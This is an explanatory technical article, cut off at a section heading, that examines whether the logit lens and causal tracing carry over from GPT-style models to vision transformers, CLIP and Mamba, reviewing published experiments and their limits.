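# Do the logit lens and causal tracing work beyond language transformers? Tests on vision transformers, CLIP and state-space models

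## How the logit lens and causal tracing work, and what they assume about a model

The logit lens and causal tracing are two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) as well as its outputs. The logit lens turns an activation from the middle of a language model into a ranked list of words. Causal tracing damages the input, restores one activation from an undamaged run, and measures how much of the original answer returns. Researchers developed both between 2020 and 2022 on GPT-style models, which are transformers that read text from left to right and predict the next word.

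Other researchers have since tried the two techniques on networks with a different design from GPT: image classifiers, the image half of CLIP (a model that matches pictures to captions), and state-space models such as Mamba, which process text without a transformer's attention mechanism. How well the techniques work on these networks depends on which features of GPT the techniques rely on.

### The residual stream

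A GPT model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vector passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's update. Researchers call this vector, which each layer updates, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as holding little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and a prediction of the next token by the last.

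Each transformer layer updates a token's vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in GPT only from earlier ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary.

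A model's internal vectors can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The logit lens reads vectors from this grid, and causal tracing overwrites them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer built around the grid for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

### The logit lens and its successors

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in an online post about GPT-2 with the title *interpreting GPT*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, later gave it a short derivation. Applying the update rule over and over expresses the model's final scores in terms of the stream at any layer $\ell$:

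$$\text{output}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

So far this is exact. Now set every later update to zero. The sum vanishes and leaves the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The formula gives the scores the model would produce if its remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training and no parameters beyond the model's own.

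The lens's weak point is that it replaces the missing updates with zero, which is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers' updates average far from zero, the network may have learned to rely on that average as a constant, and a vector without it is unlike any the output matrix received in training. On GPT-2 this does little harm, and the decoded predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, in an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also measured a systematic bias towards some words and away from others, which was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

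The logit lens already gives garbled readings on some ordinary left-to-right transformers, the kind of model it was meant for. Garbled readings from Mamba or an image classifier are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't transfer to other architectures.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a repair, puts a trained affine map in front of the logit lens, one for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

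The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average update from the layers after $\ell$, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. The map is trained to match the model's own final output, not the correct answer, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. But training does reward it for predicting the final output before the model has computed it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the trained map can hide intermediate steps and return something close to the final prediction.

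A later variant, the Jacobian lens, dates from July 2026, when Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented it to a general audience. It multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$ before decoding. This matrix is the average Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the last layer, or the average effect of a tiny change in the stream at one token on the final stream at that token and all later ones. The original work averaged over a thousand prompts. The squares of an image have no earlier-to-later order as text tokens do, so using this lens on an image model requires a different average.

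None of these lenses shows whether the model uses what the lens decodes, and finding out takes an intervention. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The state's name was equally readable at the city's token and at the end of the prompt, where the answer appears. Swapping in a different state at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, but the model made no use of the state decoded at the end of the prompt.

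### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues designed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where a language model recalls a fact. Their running example is a prompt about the Space Needle, which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run the model reads the prompt as written, and the experimenter records every activation on the grid.
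2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model no longer has good information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but at one chosen token and layer the experimenter overwrites the activation with its value from the clean run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual.

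Repeating the third run for every cell gives a map of the places where a single clean activation is enough to bring the answer back. The score for a cell is its indirect effect, the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and that restoring one activation lifts it to 0.38. The effect is (0.38 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60. That activation brings back 60 per cent of what the noise destroyed. (The match with the clean probability is a coincidence.)

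Meng and colleagues reported only the numerator, which would be 0.33 here. The division comes from later work such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). It matters when comparing models, because a raw difference of 0.33 has a different meaning for a model that started at 0.60 than for one that started at 0.95. The share becomes erratic when the corruption barely lowers the answer's probability, because the denominator is then close to zero. The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, restoring an activation can lower the answer's probability further, and Meng and colleagues saw small negative effects of this kind in their largest model.

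### The GPT result that serves as the baseline

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly. They ran each trace with ten samples of noise, which had three times the standard deviation of the model's input vectors. The noise lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The shares in the last column below are fractions of this drop, which they report as 18.6 points.

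| Restored activation | Location | Average rise in probability | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one vector | Subject's last token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 0.47 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers together | Subject's last token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points | 0.35 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers together | Subject's last token | 1.6 points | 0.09 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers together | Prompt's last token, around layer 32 | about 8 points | 0.43 |

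Restoring hidden states has a large effect at two sites. The early site, which was the new finding, is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where MLP outputs carry most of the effect. The late site is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention carries the effect. Part of the late effect is guaranteed because the model computes its answer from the last token's final vector, so restoring that vector completely restores the answer.

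The table uses ten-layer windows because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues concluded from this that the decisive information builds up over several layers. Anyone repeating the experiment on another architecture also has to choose a window, and a wider one will tend to show a larger effect.

To check the role of the MLPs, they restored the residual stream at the early site while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The effect of restoring the lowest layers disappeared. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such drop. They inferred that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

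The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the peaks were at different depths and early attention had a more visible role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. But the pattern is an average, and individual traces can differ from it. For "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was the first word of the name, not the last. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the average calculation and found the pattern less stable than the original had suggested, with many individual traces that lack the division into two sites. A failure to find two distinct sites in Mamba or CLIP should therefore be compared with the actual GPT results, where the division is also somewhat unclear.

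### The other architectures, briefly

A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector called an image token. It adds one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the image. The layers have the same two parts as in GPT, but attention runs in both directions, so every token can draw on every other. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes the usual final step, in which the model passes the class token's final vector through one linear layer to get a score for each image class. The model doesn't use the other final vectors, as *PatchRot* (2022) also notes.

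If a model's output is computed only from the class token, the image tokens cannot affect it after the last block, because no later attention layer can carry their content to the class token. Restoring an image token there has exactly zero effect, even if its vector describes the object perfectly. Restoring the same token one block earlier can still change the output, because the last attention layer can pass its content to the class token.

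Some vision transformers end differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, put a small network with a hidden layer on top of the class token, so no single matrix led from the stream to the classes. It also tested a version that averages the image tokens instead, which worked about as well with the right learning rate. In that version the zero disappears, because every final image token reaches the output.

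CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its caption closer together in a shared space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The image encoder can be a vision transformer, but its last linear map outputs a vector in the shared space instead of class scores. To classify a picture, one encodes several candidate captions and picks the caption whose vector is nearest to the picture's.

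Mamba is a language model with the same task and left-to-right order as GPT, but its blocks have no attention and no separate MLP. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) explain in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that information moves between tokens in two ways, through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and through a state-space layer. The state-space layer keeps a recurrent memory of fixed size. At each token, it lets part of the memory fade, writes new information and reads out a result, and the current input controls the amount of each. A gate computed from the same token then multiplies the result before the block adds it to the residual stream. Some newer models alternate these blocks with attention layers.

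### What the methods take for granted

The logit lens assumes that a person can read the rows of a model's output matrix. In GPT, each row belongs to one token of the vocabulary, but a token doesn't always match a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens, so a lens that shows "photo" doesn't identify the concept. In a classifier, each row belongs to a named class from a short list fixed before training. The dimensions of CLIP's shared space have no names, so whoever applies the lens must supply a vocabulary.

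The second assumption is that every layer adds its output to a single stream. Paulo and colleagues argue that the lenses need only this in principle, provided the model uses pre-norm residual blocks, which normalise the input to each block and leave the running sum unchanged. Older transformers normalise after the addition, and they consider it unclear whether the layers of those models can be viewed as gradually refining a prediction. Standard vision transformers and Mamba both use pre-norm residual blocks. The argument is reasonable and has a precedent in earlier work that used trained probes to decode predictions from the middle layers of image classifiers. But addition guarantees only that the lens formula makes sense, not that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and Belrose and colleagues found that the coordinates drift with depth even in GPT-style models. Mamba's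 recurrent memory is also outside the stream, so a lens applied to the stream at one token cannot decode what the memory carries past that token.

GPT is trained to make a prediction at every position. The vector above "Space" has to predict "Needle", so it makes sense to decode the vector at any position with the output matrix. A vision transformer that reads its class token isn't trained to make predictions from its image tokens. In their paper on *Prisma*, a software toolkit for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) list this among the differences between vision and language, along with the lack of a fixed dictionary of image tokens and the distinct statistics of the class token. Multiplying an image token by the output matrix still gives a class name, but the model wasn't trained to predict a class there.

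Causal tracing needs a way to corrupt the input that removes one piece of information but otherwise keeps the input similar to what the model was trained on. Adding noise to word vectors is already a compromise, because a noisy vector corresponds to no word. Meng and colleagues still found the early site when they tried other kinds of noise and when they also corrupted an extra token after the subject. Noise a third as strong did too little damage to be useful. For text, one can instead replace the subject with another, such as "France" with "Japan", so that both prompts are ordinary sentences and line up token by token. Two photographs, however, do not line up square by square. An object spreads over many squares, its surroundings give clues to what it is, and the network may process a patch of noise as a texture.

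The finding that MLPs dominate the early site depends on being able to restore modules separately. In a transformer, attention and the MLP each add their own term to the residual stream, so either can be restored alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) restored the state-space output, the gate and the output of the whole block one at a time. But the state-space output and the gate are multiplied together, so a restored state-space output still passes through a corrupted gate, and a low score may be due to the gate.

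Some follow-up experiments also use a knockout, which cuts the connection between two tokens, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Attention makes this easy because it computes a weight for each pair of tokens, and the experimenter can set one weight to zero. A state-space layer blends all earlier tokens into one memory and stores no weight for any pair, although its equations can be rewritten to give a similar weight.

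### Three questions inside "model-agnostic"

Calling an interpretability method model-agnostic can be any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the procedure runs. The logit lens needs vectors of the right width and an output matrix to multiply them by. Causal tracing needs access to the activations and a numerical output to measure. Nearly every network discussed here meets these requirements, though some need a makeshift output matrix. Either method can produce a heatmap even when the result is meaningless.

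The readings do not always mean what they meant in GPT, even when the same calculation can be run. For the image token that decodes to "dog", the arithmetic is the same as for a GPT token, but the result does not show what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, because the model never produces output from that position. The problem is milder in Mamba. The versions that Paulo and colleagues tested use the same matrix to read words in and to write them out, so a lens on the first layers largely returns the input.

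Joseph and colleagues also seem to disagree with Paulo and colleagues here. Joseph and colleagues hold that vision needs specialised tools rather than adapted language libraries, while Paulo and colleagues hold that a lens needs little more than residual blocks. Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because residual blocks make it possible to apply a lens, while the doubts about vision concern what the lens's output represents. Joseph and colleagues' own toolkit, *Prisma*, includes a logit lens.

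The strongest claim is that the methods reproduce the findings from language transformers, where predictions sharpen with depth and causal tracing finds an early site at the subject and a late site at the end of the prompt. Failing to reproduce these findings does not necessarily count against the method. Mamba has no MLPs, so it cannot have an early site in its MLP outputs, and a trace that locates the effect in another component may be correct. The result could also be an artefact of how the input was corrupted or of the window of layers restored. The trace alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that add a second intervention, such as an edit or a knockout at the location the trace indicates.

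## Reading image classes from the layers of a vision transformer

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the logit lens to image classifiers, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They decoded every token after every block in seven vision transformers, including the image tokens, which most of these models do not use directly for their output. They sampled five images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of the labelled objects.

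### The projection and the missing normalisation

Vilas and colleagues call the classifier's output matrix $E$. They treat each row as a prototype of its class, because the model scores a class by multiplying that row with the class token's final vector. Their lens applies the same multiplication to the vector $x_i^b$ of any token $i$ after any block $b$:

$$p_i^b = E\,x_i^b$$

For a model with 1,000 classes, the result is a list of 1,000 scores. Only the scores for the class token after the last block are the model's prediction.

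Unlike the GPT version of the lens, this formula has no normalisation. Neither do the equations in the paper's appendix, where each block adds an attention output and then an MLP output to the stream. But those equations also omit the normalisation inside each block, which standard vision transformers have, so Vilas and colleagues may have left normalisation out of the notation but kept it in the code, though the paper does not make this clear.

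The difference can affect the readings. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. With it, the scores become

$$E\,\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,E\,[\,g \odot (x-\mu)\,] + E\beta$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Dividing by $\sigma$ would leave the order of the classes alone if nothing else changed. The gain stretches some coordinates more than others, though, and $E\beta$ gives some classes a fixed bonus, so the top class with normalisation can differ from the top class without it.

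### Class identifiability

To measure how well a token decodes, Vilas and colleagues sort the classes by score and find the position of the correct one, counting from zero. Class identifiability is then

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

If the correct class comes fourth out of 1,000, its rank is 3 and the score is 1 − 3/1,000 = 0.997. A random ordering gives about 0.5 on average. High scores are easy to overrate, because at 0.95 there are still fifty wrong classes ahead of the correct one.

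The class identifiability rate is a stricter measure. It is the percentage of image tokens with a score of exactly 1, which means the correct class has the highest score. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a rate of 0.1 per cent.

The mean score rose from block to block in all seven models for both the class token and the image tokens, with more variation among the image tokens. The stricter rates in the last block were as follows.

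| Model | Distinguishing feature | Rate in last block |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, squares of 32 by 32 pixels | 60.73% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, squares of 16 by 16 pixels | 67.04% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 72.58% |
| MIIL | First trained on a version of ImageNet with better labels | 78.52% |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on a dataset with 100 classes | 90.35% |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns tokens with the classes | 79.64% |
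| GAP | Averages the image tokens instead of using a class token | 52.09% |

These rates are far above chance, but they aren't a fair ranking of the models. The CIFAR100 model chooses among 100 classes, so guessing alone would score 1 per cent. The Refinement model has a module meant to align intermediate tokens with the classes, though MIIL scored within about a percentage point of it without one.

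Vilas and colleagues also counted the pictures in which the correct class ranked first for at least one image token. For the six models tested on ImageNet-S, this share was between 95.52 and 98.53 per cent, while the models' own accuracy was between 81.71 and 86.26 per cent. They conclude that even a misclassified picture often has tokens that encode the right class. That is probably true, but the comparison favours the tokens, because the model makes only one prediction per picture, while a picture divided into 49 squares provides 49 chances to find the correct class. Random guessing would succeed in only about 5 per cent of such pictures, so chance can't explain the result. However, someone without the correct label would not know which token to use.

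### What the squares get from each other

A single patch of sky or fur rarely identifies an object, so the class information in an image token presumably depends on other patches. Vilas and colleagues tested this in ViT-B/32 by setting the attention weights between different image tokens to zero. The identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

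When they instead cut the attention between the image tokens and the class token, the rate did not change, so the image tokens do not copy their class from the class token. This is also a partial control for the first result, because it shows that setting attention weights to zero does not by itself ruin the readings. But isolating every square is a much larger disturbance, so some of the fall to 0.12 per cent may come from activations unlike any the network produced in training.

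The paper describes the first cut as between image tokens, which would leave the class token able to carry information from one square to another. But the code's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, call this setting "self_only", which suggests that each token could attend only to itself.

The outlines in ImageNet-S separate squares that show the object from squares that show its surroundings. Object tokens decoded to the correct class in earlier blocks and more often than background tokens. The gap was modest by the last block of ViT-B/32, where 71.91 per cent of object tokens and 56.24 per cent of background tokens decoded to the object's class.

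Either the background tokens pick up the class from the object tokens through attention, or the surroundings themselves indicate the class. Vilas and colleagues removed one group of tokens from the input and measured the other:

| Tokens measured | All tokens present | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

With the object gone, the background kept about two-thirds of its original rate, so copying from the object explains the smaller part of the background readings. The model has also learned which surroundings go with which class. Earlier work had found the same in convolutional networks, an older type of image model, and linked it to poor performance on pictures unlike those in training. Removing the surroundings also lowered the rate for the object tokens by 27 points. A map of last-block readings therefore shows where the model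 has evidence for a class, which can be well outside the object.

### Decoding tokens that training never projected

In a vision transformer with a class token, training applies the output matrix only to the class token at the final layer. Reading an image token at an earlier layer therefore applies the matrix to a layer it was not trained on, as in GPT, and to a token position it was not trained on at any layer.

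The last block is the extreme case, because an image token's final vector cannot affect the output and so training does not correct it. In the ImageNet models with a class token, 60 to 79 per cent of these vectors still decode to the correct class. One possible explanation is that the last block applies the same attention and MLP weights to every token. Training shaped these weights to turn the class token into a vector that $E$ can classify, and they may do something similar to image tokens. Vilas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

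If the explanation is right, the readings are a by-product of the architecture, and another network could classify equally well without them. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that a correct output can leave part of a network's internal design open. It constructs a one-layer transformer that embeds each square separately and lets the class token attend equally to all tokens. The class token's output equals that of the optimal classifier for every nonzero value of a free parameter, so training on the output alone could not favour one value over another. The construction has one number per square and is much simpler than a working classifier, so it gives little evidence about how trained networks usually turn out.

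The GAP model provides a useful comparison because its image tokens do feed the output. (GAP stands for global average pooling.) The model averages their final vectors and multiplies the average by $E$. Apart from any normalisation in between, this is the same as averaging the scores of the separate tokens:

$$E\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\Big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\,x_i$$

In the last block of the GAP model, the lens gives each token's exact contribution to the result, without extrapolating. Yet this model had the lowest identifiability rate, 52.09 per cent, when one might expect it to have the highest.

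A pooled model averages its tokens' scores, so each token can carry part of the evidence and the model can answer correctly even when no single token ranks the correct class first. Suppose one token scores 3 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for fox, and another scores 3 for dog, 0 for cat and 4 for fox. The averages are 3, 2 and 2, so the model correctly answers "dog". In 98.53 per cent of pictures, at least one of the pooled model's tokens ranked the correct class first, the highest figure among the six models.

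A high identifiability rate is therefore weak evidence that reading image tokens is valid. The rate measures how widely the answer has spread across the squares, and it was lowest in the only model where reading image tokens is directly justified.

### Attention, MLPs and key-value memories

Vilas and colleagues also applied $E$ to the output of each attention and MLP layer, and to the layers' weights. The second analysis relies on a description of MLPs that came from research on language models. An MLP computes

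$$\text{MLP}(X) = \text{GELU}(X\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the tokens and GELU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a key, a pattern to match against the token. The row of $W_{\text{out}}$ with the same number is the value, and the strength of the match determines how much of the value the layer adds to the stream. Multiplying a value by $E$ shows which classes it promotes. Attention layers permit a similar analysis, except that the match also depends on other tokens.

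In block 11 of ViT-B/32, one value promoted several breeds of dog, another promoted three kinds of spider, the spider-like harvestman and "spider web", and a third promoted strawberry, pineapple, banana and tray. Values that closely matched a class were more common in deep blocks than in a randomly initialised model. The closest matches were in MLPs. Attention layers made weaker changes towards the correct class than MLPs did, but earlier and in more tokens.

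Vilas and colleagues also tested whether this mechanism was more common in correctly classified images. They took the five most active keys for each token and checked whether their values promoted the correct class. In the next-to-last MLP layers of every model except GAP, the values did so significantly more often when the model's answer was right. This is a correlation, as they did not edit the values to see whether the answer would change.

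The depth at which MLPs have the most influence fits how information reaches the output. In ViT-B/32, the MLP whose top class most often became the residual stream's top class was in block 11 of 12. The MLP in block 12 changes the image tokens only after the class token has attended to them for the last time, so those changes can't affect the output. In the GAP model, which still uses the image tokens after that point, the final block's MLP had the most influence. This match between the lens readings and the architecture is some of the better evidence that the lens detects real processing.

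However, the GAP model showed little sign of key-value memories. Few of its values resembled a single class, and its most active keys seldom led to values for the correct class. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the model may spread each class over many values. Their measure is based on the single closest value, so it would miss this.

The missing normalisation matters more for another of their results. They compared the correct class's score in each layer's output with its score in the layer's input. Attention outputs scored higher than their inputs more often than chance at some depths, while MLP outputs did so only near the end of the network. A raw score grows with the length of the vector, and a layer's output can be much shorter or longer than its input, so length alone could explain some of the difference between attention and MLPs.

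### Linear probes and the tokens that matter

The usual alternative to the lens is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. A probe can learn its own way of reading each layer, while the lens must use the model's output matrix. Vilas and colleagues argue that this freedom is a drawback, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test this, they needed a measure of which image tokens matter to the model.

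Their measure decodes the class token at some block and computes its error on a chosen class. It then calculates how fast the error would fall if the class token attended more to a given square. Summing these rates over all blocks and attention heads gives a map of important squares. They checked the map on ViT-B/32 by removing squares in order of importance and recording the model's average accuracy along the way.

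| Order of removal | Vilas and colleagues' map | Established method | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | 83.63% | 84.54% | Higher |
| Most important first | 41.28% | 39.29% | Lower |

The established method (Chefer et al., 2021) did slightly better in both tests. But ordering the squares by the map worked clearly better than ordering them at random, and the model's accuracy held steady or improved with up to 60 per cent of the image's squares removed.

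To compare probes with the lens, Vilas and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token position and layer, with ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes identified the correct class more often than the lens did. But they were worse than the lens at identifying which squares the model relied on. When the researchers removed squares in the order of the probes' scores, those scores did not significantly predict the model's reliance on them.

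The test was not quite fair to the probes. Their scores ranked each square by how readable the correct class was there, while the map ranked it by how much extra attention to it would help the class token, which already takes account of the route to the output. This difference may explain some of the map's advantage. Ranking the squares by class identifiability alone under the lens would have been a fairer test. Later experiments that overwrote activations in a vision transformer still support the general warning about probes, because they found readable information that had no effect on the model's answer. The warning also applies to the lens's own readings of image tokens.

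### A vocabulary of 1,000 labels

Sonia Joseph, who later led the *Prisma* paper, wrote the 2024 post *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* in collaboration with Neel Nanda. She fed each image token to the model's classification head as if it were the class token, then drew an emoji for the highest-scoring class on that token's square of the image. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the squares with the cat decoded to "cat" and those with the toilet decoded to "toilet".

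The map looks like a segmentation, a division of the picture into its objects, though the model was trained with only one label per picture. Joseph reports similar maps for a few other photographs. The averages from Vilas and colleagues suggest that such a clean division is not typical, since more than half of the background tokens in ViT-B/32 took on the class of the main object. A toilet is also an unusually favourable background because it has its own ImageNet label.

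Other readings were odd. In a photograph of children with a lion, the squares with the children decoded to "abaya", a long robe. The centre of a green apple decoded to "bagel". Joseph suggests that the first error may reflect an ethnic bias in the model, and also blames the vocabulary, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes have to cover everything the model could represent. The lens returns the closest class even when none fits well.

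A language model's vocabulary also has gaps, but it is about fifty times as large as ImageNet's label set and contains most common words. In Joseph's example, a yellow square on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". ImageNet has a label for "goldfinch" but none for "yellow" or "animal". If the square's vector encodes only "yellow", the lens may still print "goldfinch" and make the model's representation look more specific than it is.

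The same problem makes it hard to interpret changes from layer to layer. In one of Joseph's examples, the decoded class for an image of a cat was a dog just before block 9 and a cat just before block 10. The model may have first represented the animal as a dog. It may equally have represented an animal in general, which the list has no label for because it names only species and breeds. CLIP avoids the fixed list because researchers can compare its image vectors with any text they choose.

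The early layers gave poor readings, which surprised both Joseph and a commenter on the post. Joseph replied that the layers might use different coordinates, and that the readings might be misleading until someone had checked them with a tuned lens. A mismatch in coordinates could account for part of the "dog" reading. A tuned lens would help with that part, but it would not add any labels to the list.

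### Later studies of the class token

Two later studies decoded only the class token and so avoided the extrapolation to image tokens. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) used the lens to study the order in which classes settle into their final ranks. A class has settled at a layer if it keeps the same rank from that layer to the last. On 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the top-ranked class in the 24-block ViT-L/16 tended to settle first, then the second, and so on to the fifth. The analysis left out pictures whose top-ranked class settled in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers.

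They measured the tendency with a strict form of Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of classes that settle in the expected order, subtracts all other pairs, including ties, and divides by the total number of pairs. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a single activation how many of the choices had already settled.

| Model | Strict tau | Classifier accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
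| GPT2-XL | 0.187 | 91.4% | 20.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.149 | 63.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT2-XL with random weights | 0.082 | 86.1% | 33.3% |

A tau of 0.149 means that the expected order held in about 57 per cent of pairs, so the pattern in the vision model is real but weak. The last row shows that an untrained network's choices also tended to settle in order, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is built into the transformer architecture. A less interesting explanation is that a leading class with a large margin is harder for later layers to displace.

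They prefer a mechanism in which the model finishes one choice, flips an internal switch and starts on the next. As evidence, they took 200 pairs of pictures for which ViT-L/16 gave the same final answer but settled on it at least five layers apart. They copied the class token's activation from the picture where the model settled earlier into its run on the other picture. If the activation came from the settling layer or later, the model often settled on its answer for the second picture at once. If it came from an earlier layer, this almost never happened. Part of this contrast would appear even without a switch, because an activation from after the settling layer already decodes to the answer that the two pictures share.

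In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the lens to study what changes inside a classifier when further training makes it more robust to damaged pictures. They fine-tuned copies of a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 pictures each, with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three severities, and tested them on 1,000 new pictures. The original model classified 64.9 per cent of blurred pictures correctly, and the copies trained on blur reached 72.5, 74.4 and 75.3 per cent as the blur in their training increased. Training on one kind of damage hardly improved accuracy on the other.

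Gao and colleagues then applied the lens to the class token and tracked the probability of the correct class through the layers. This probability started at about the same level in all the models, but in the middle to late layers it was higher in the copies trained on the most severe damage. The correct class also ranked first at an earlier layer than in the original model, and this shift was larger for blur than for noise. They plot the layer-by-layer results as curves and give no number for the size of the shift.

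They conclude that the fine-tuned models can identify a damaged picture earlier in processing. Their measure is looser than that of Lioubashevski and colleagues, since it records the first layer at which the correct class ranks first, even if another class overtakes it in the next layer. Fine-tuning could also have brought the middle layers' coordinates closer to those of the output matrix without making the model recognise anything sooner. Their results from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, are consistent with this explanation. In autoencoders trained on the next-to-last layer, the features of a clean picture and its blurred copy were about as similar in the original model as in the one trained on the most severe blur. A tuned lens for each model would correct for differences in coordinates. If the fine-tuned models still reached the correct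 class earlier, the case for earlier recognition would be much stronger.

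## Reading CLIP's image encoder with text descriptions

With CLIP, text can supply labels that ImageNet lacks, such as "yellow". The image encoder's output matrix $P$ maps the class token's final vector into a shared space, and the text encoder can map any phrase into the same space.

### Captions in place of class labels

CLIP compares a picture $I$ with a text $t$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

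$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

The rows of a matrix $T$ are the text vectors of candidate captions, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", each scaled to length 1. The product $TP$ has one row per caption and works like the class matrix $E$ in a classifier. Dividing by the image vector's length rescales every caption's score equally, so it doesn't affect their order. At the last layer, this is how CLIP classifies images. A logit lens would apply the same steps to a class-token vector $x$ from an earlier layer, computing the cosine between $P\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)$ and each caption's text vector.

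The researcher chooses the captions, so a rank is hard to interpret without seeing the full list. A correct caption that ranks first among captions for ten animals could rank fortieth in a list full of near-synonyms. The lens also returns the closest caption even when none fits.

Captions can also be ambiguous. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found more than 220 cases in which CLIP gave a high score for the wrong reason, some because a word had two meanings. CLIP gives "crane", for example, a single vector for both the bird and the machine. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, point out that text and image vectors occupy clearly separate regions of the shared space. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret on its own and is mainly useful for comparing captions.

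### Splitting the output into a sum

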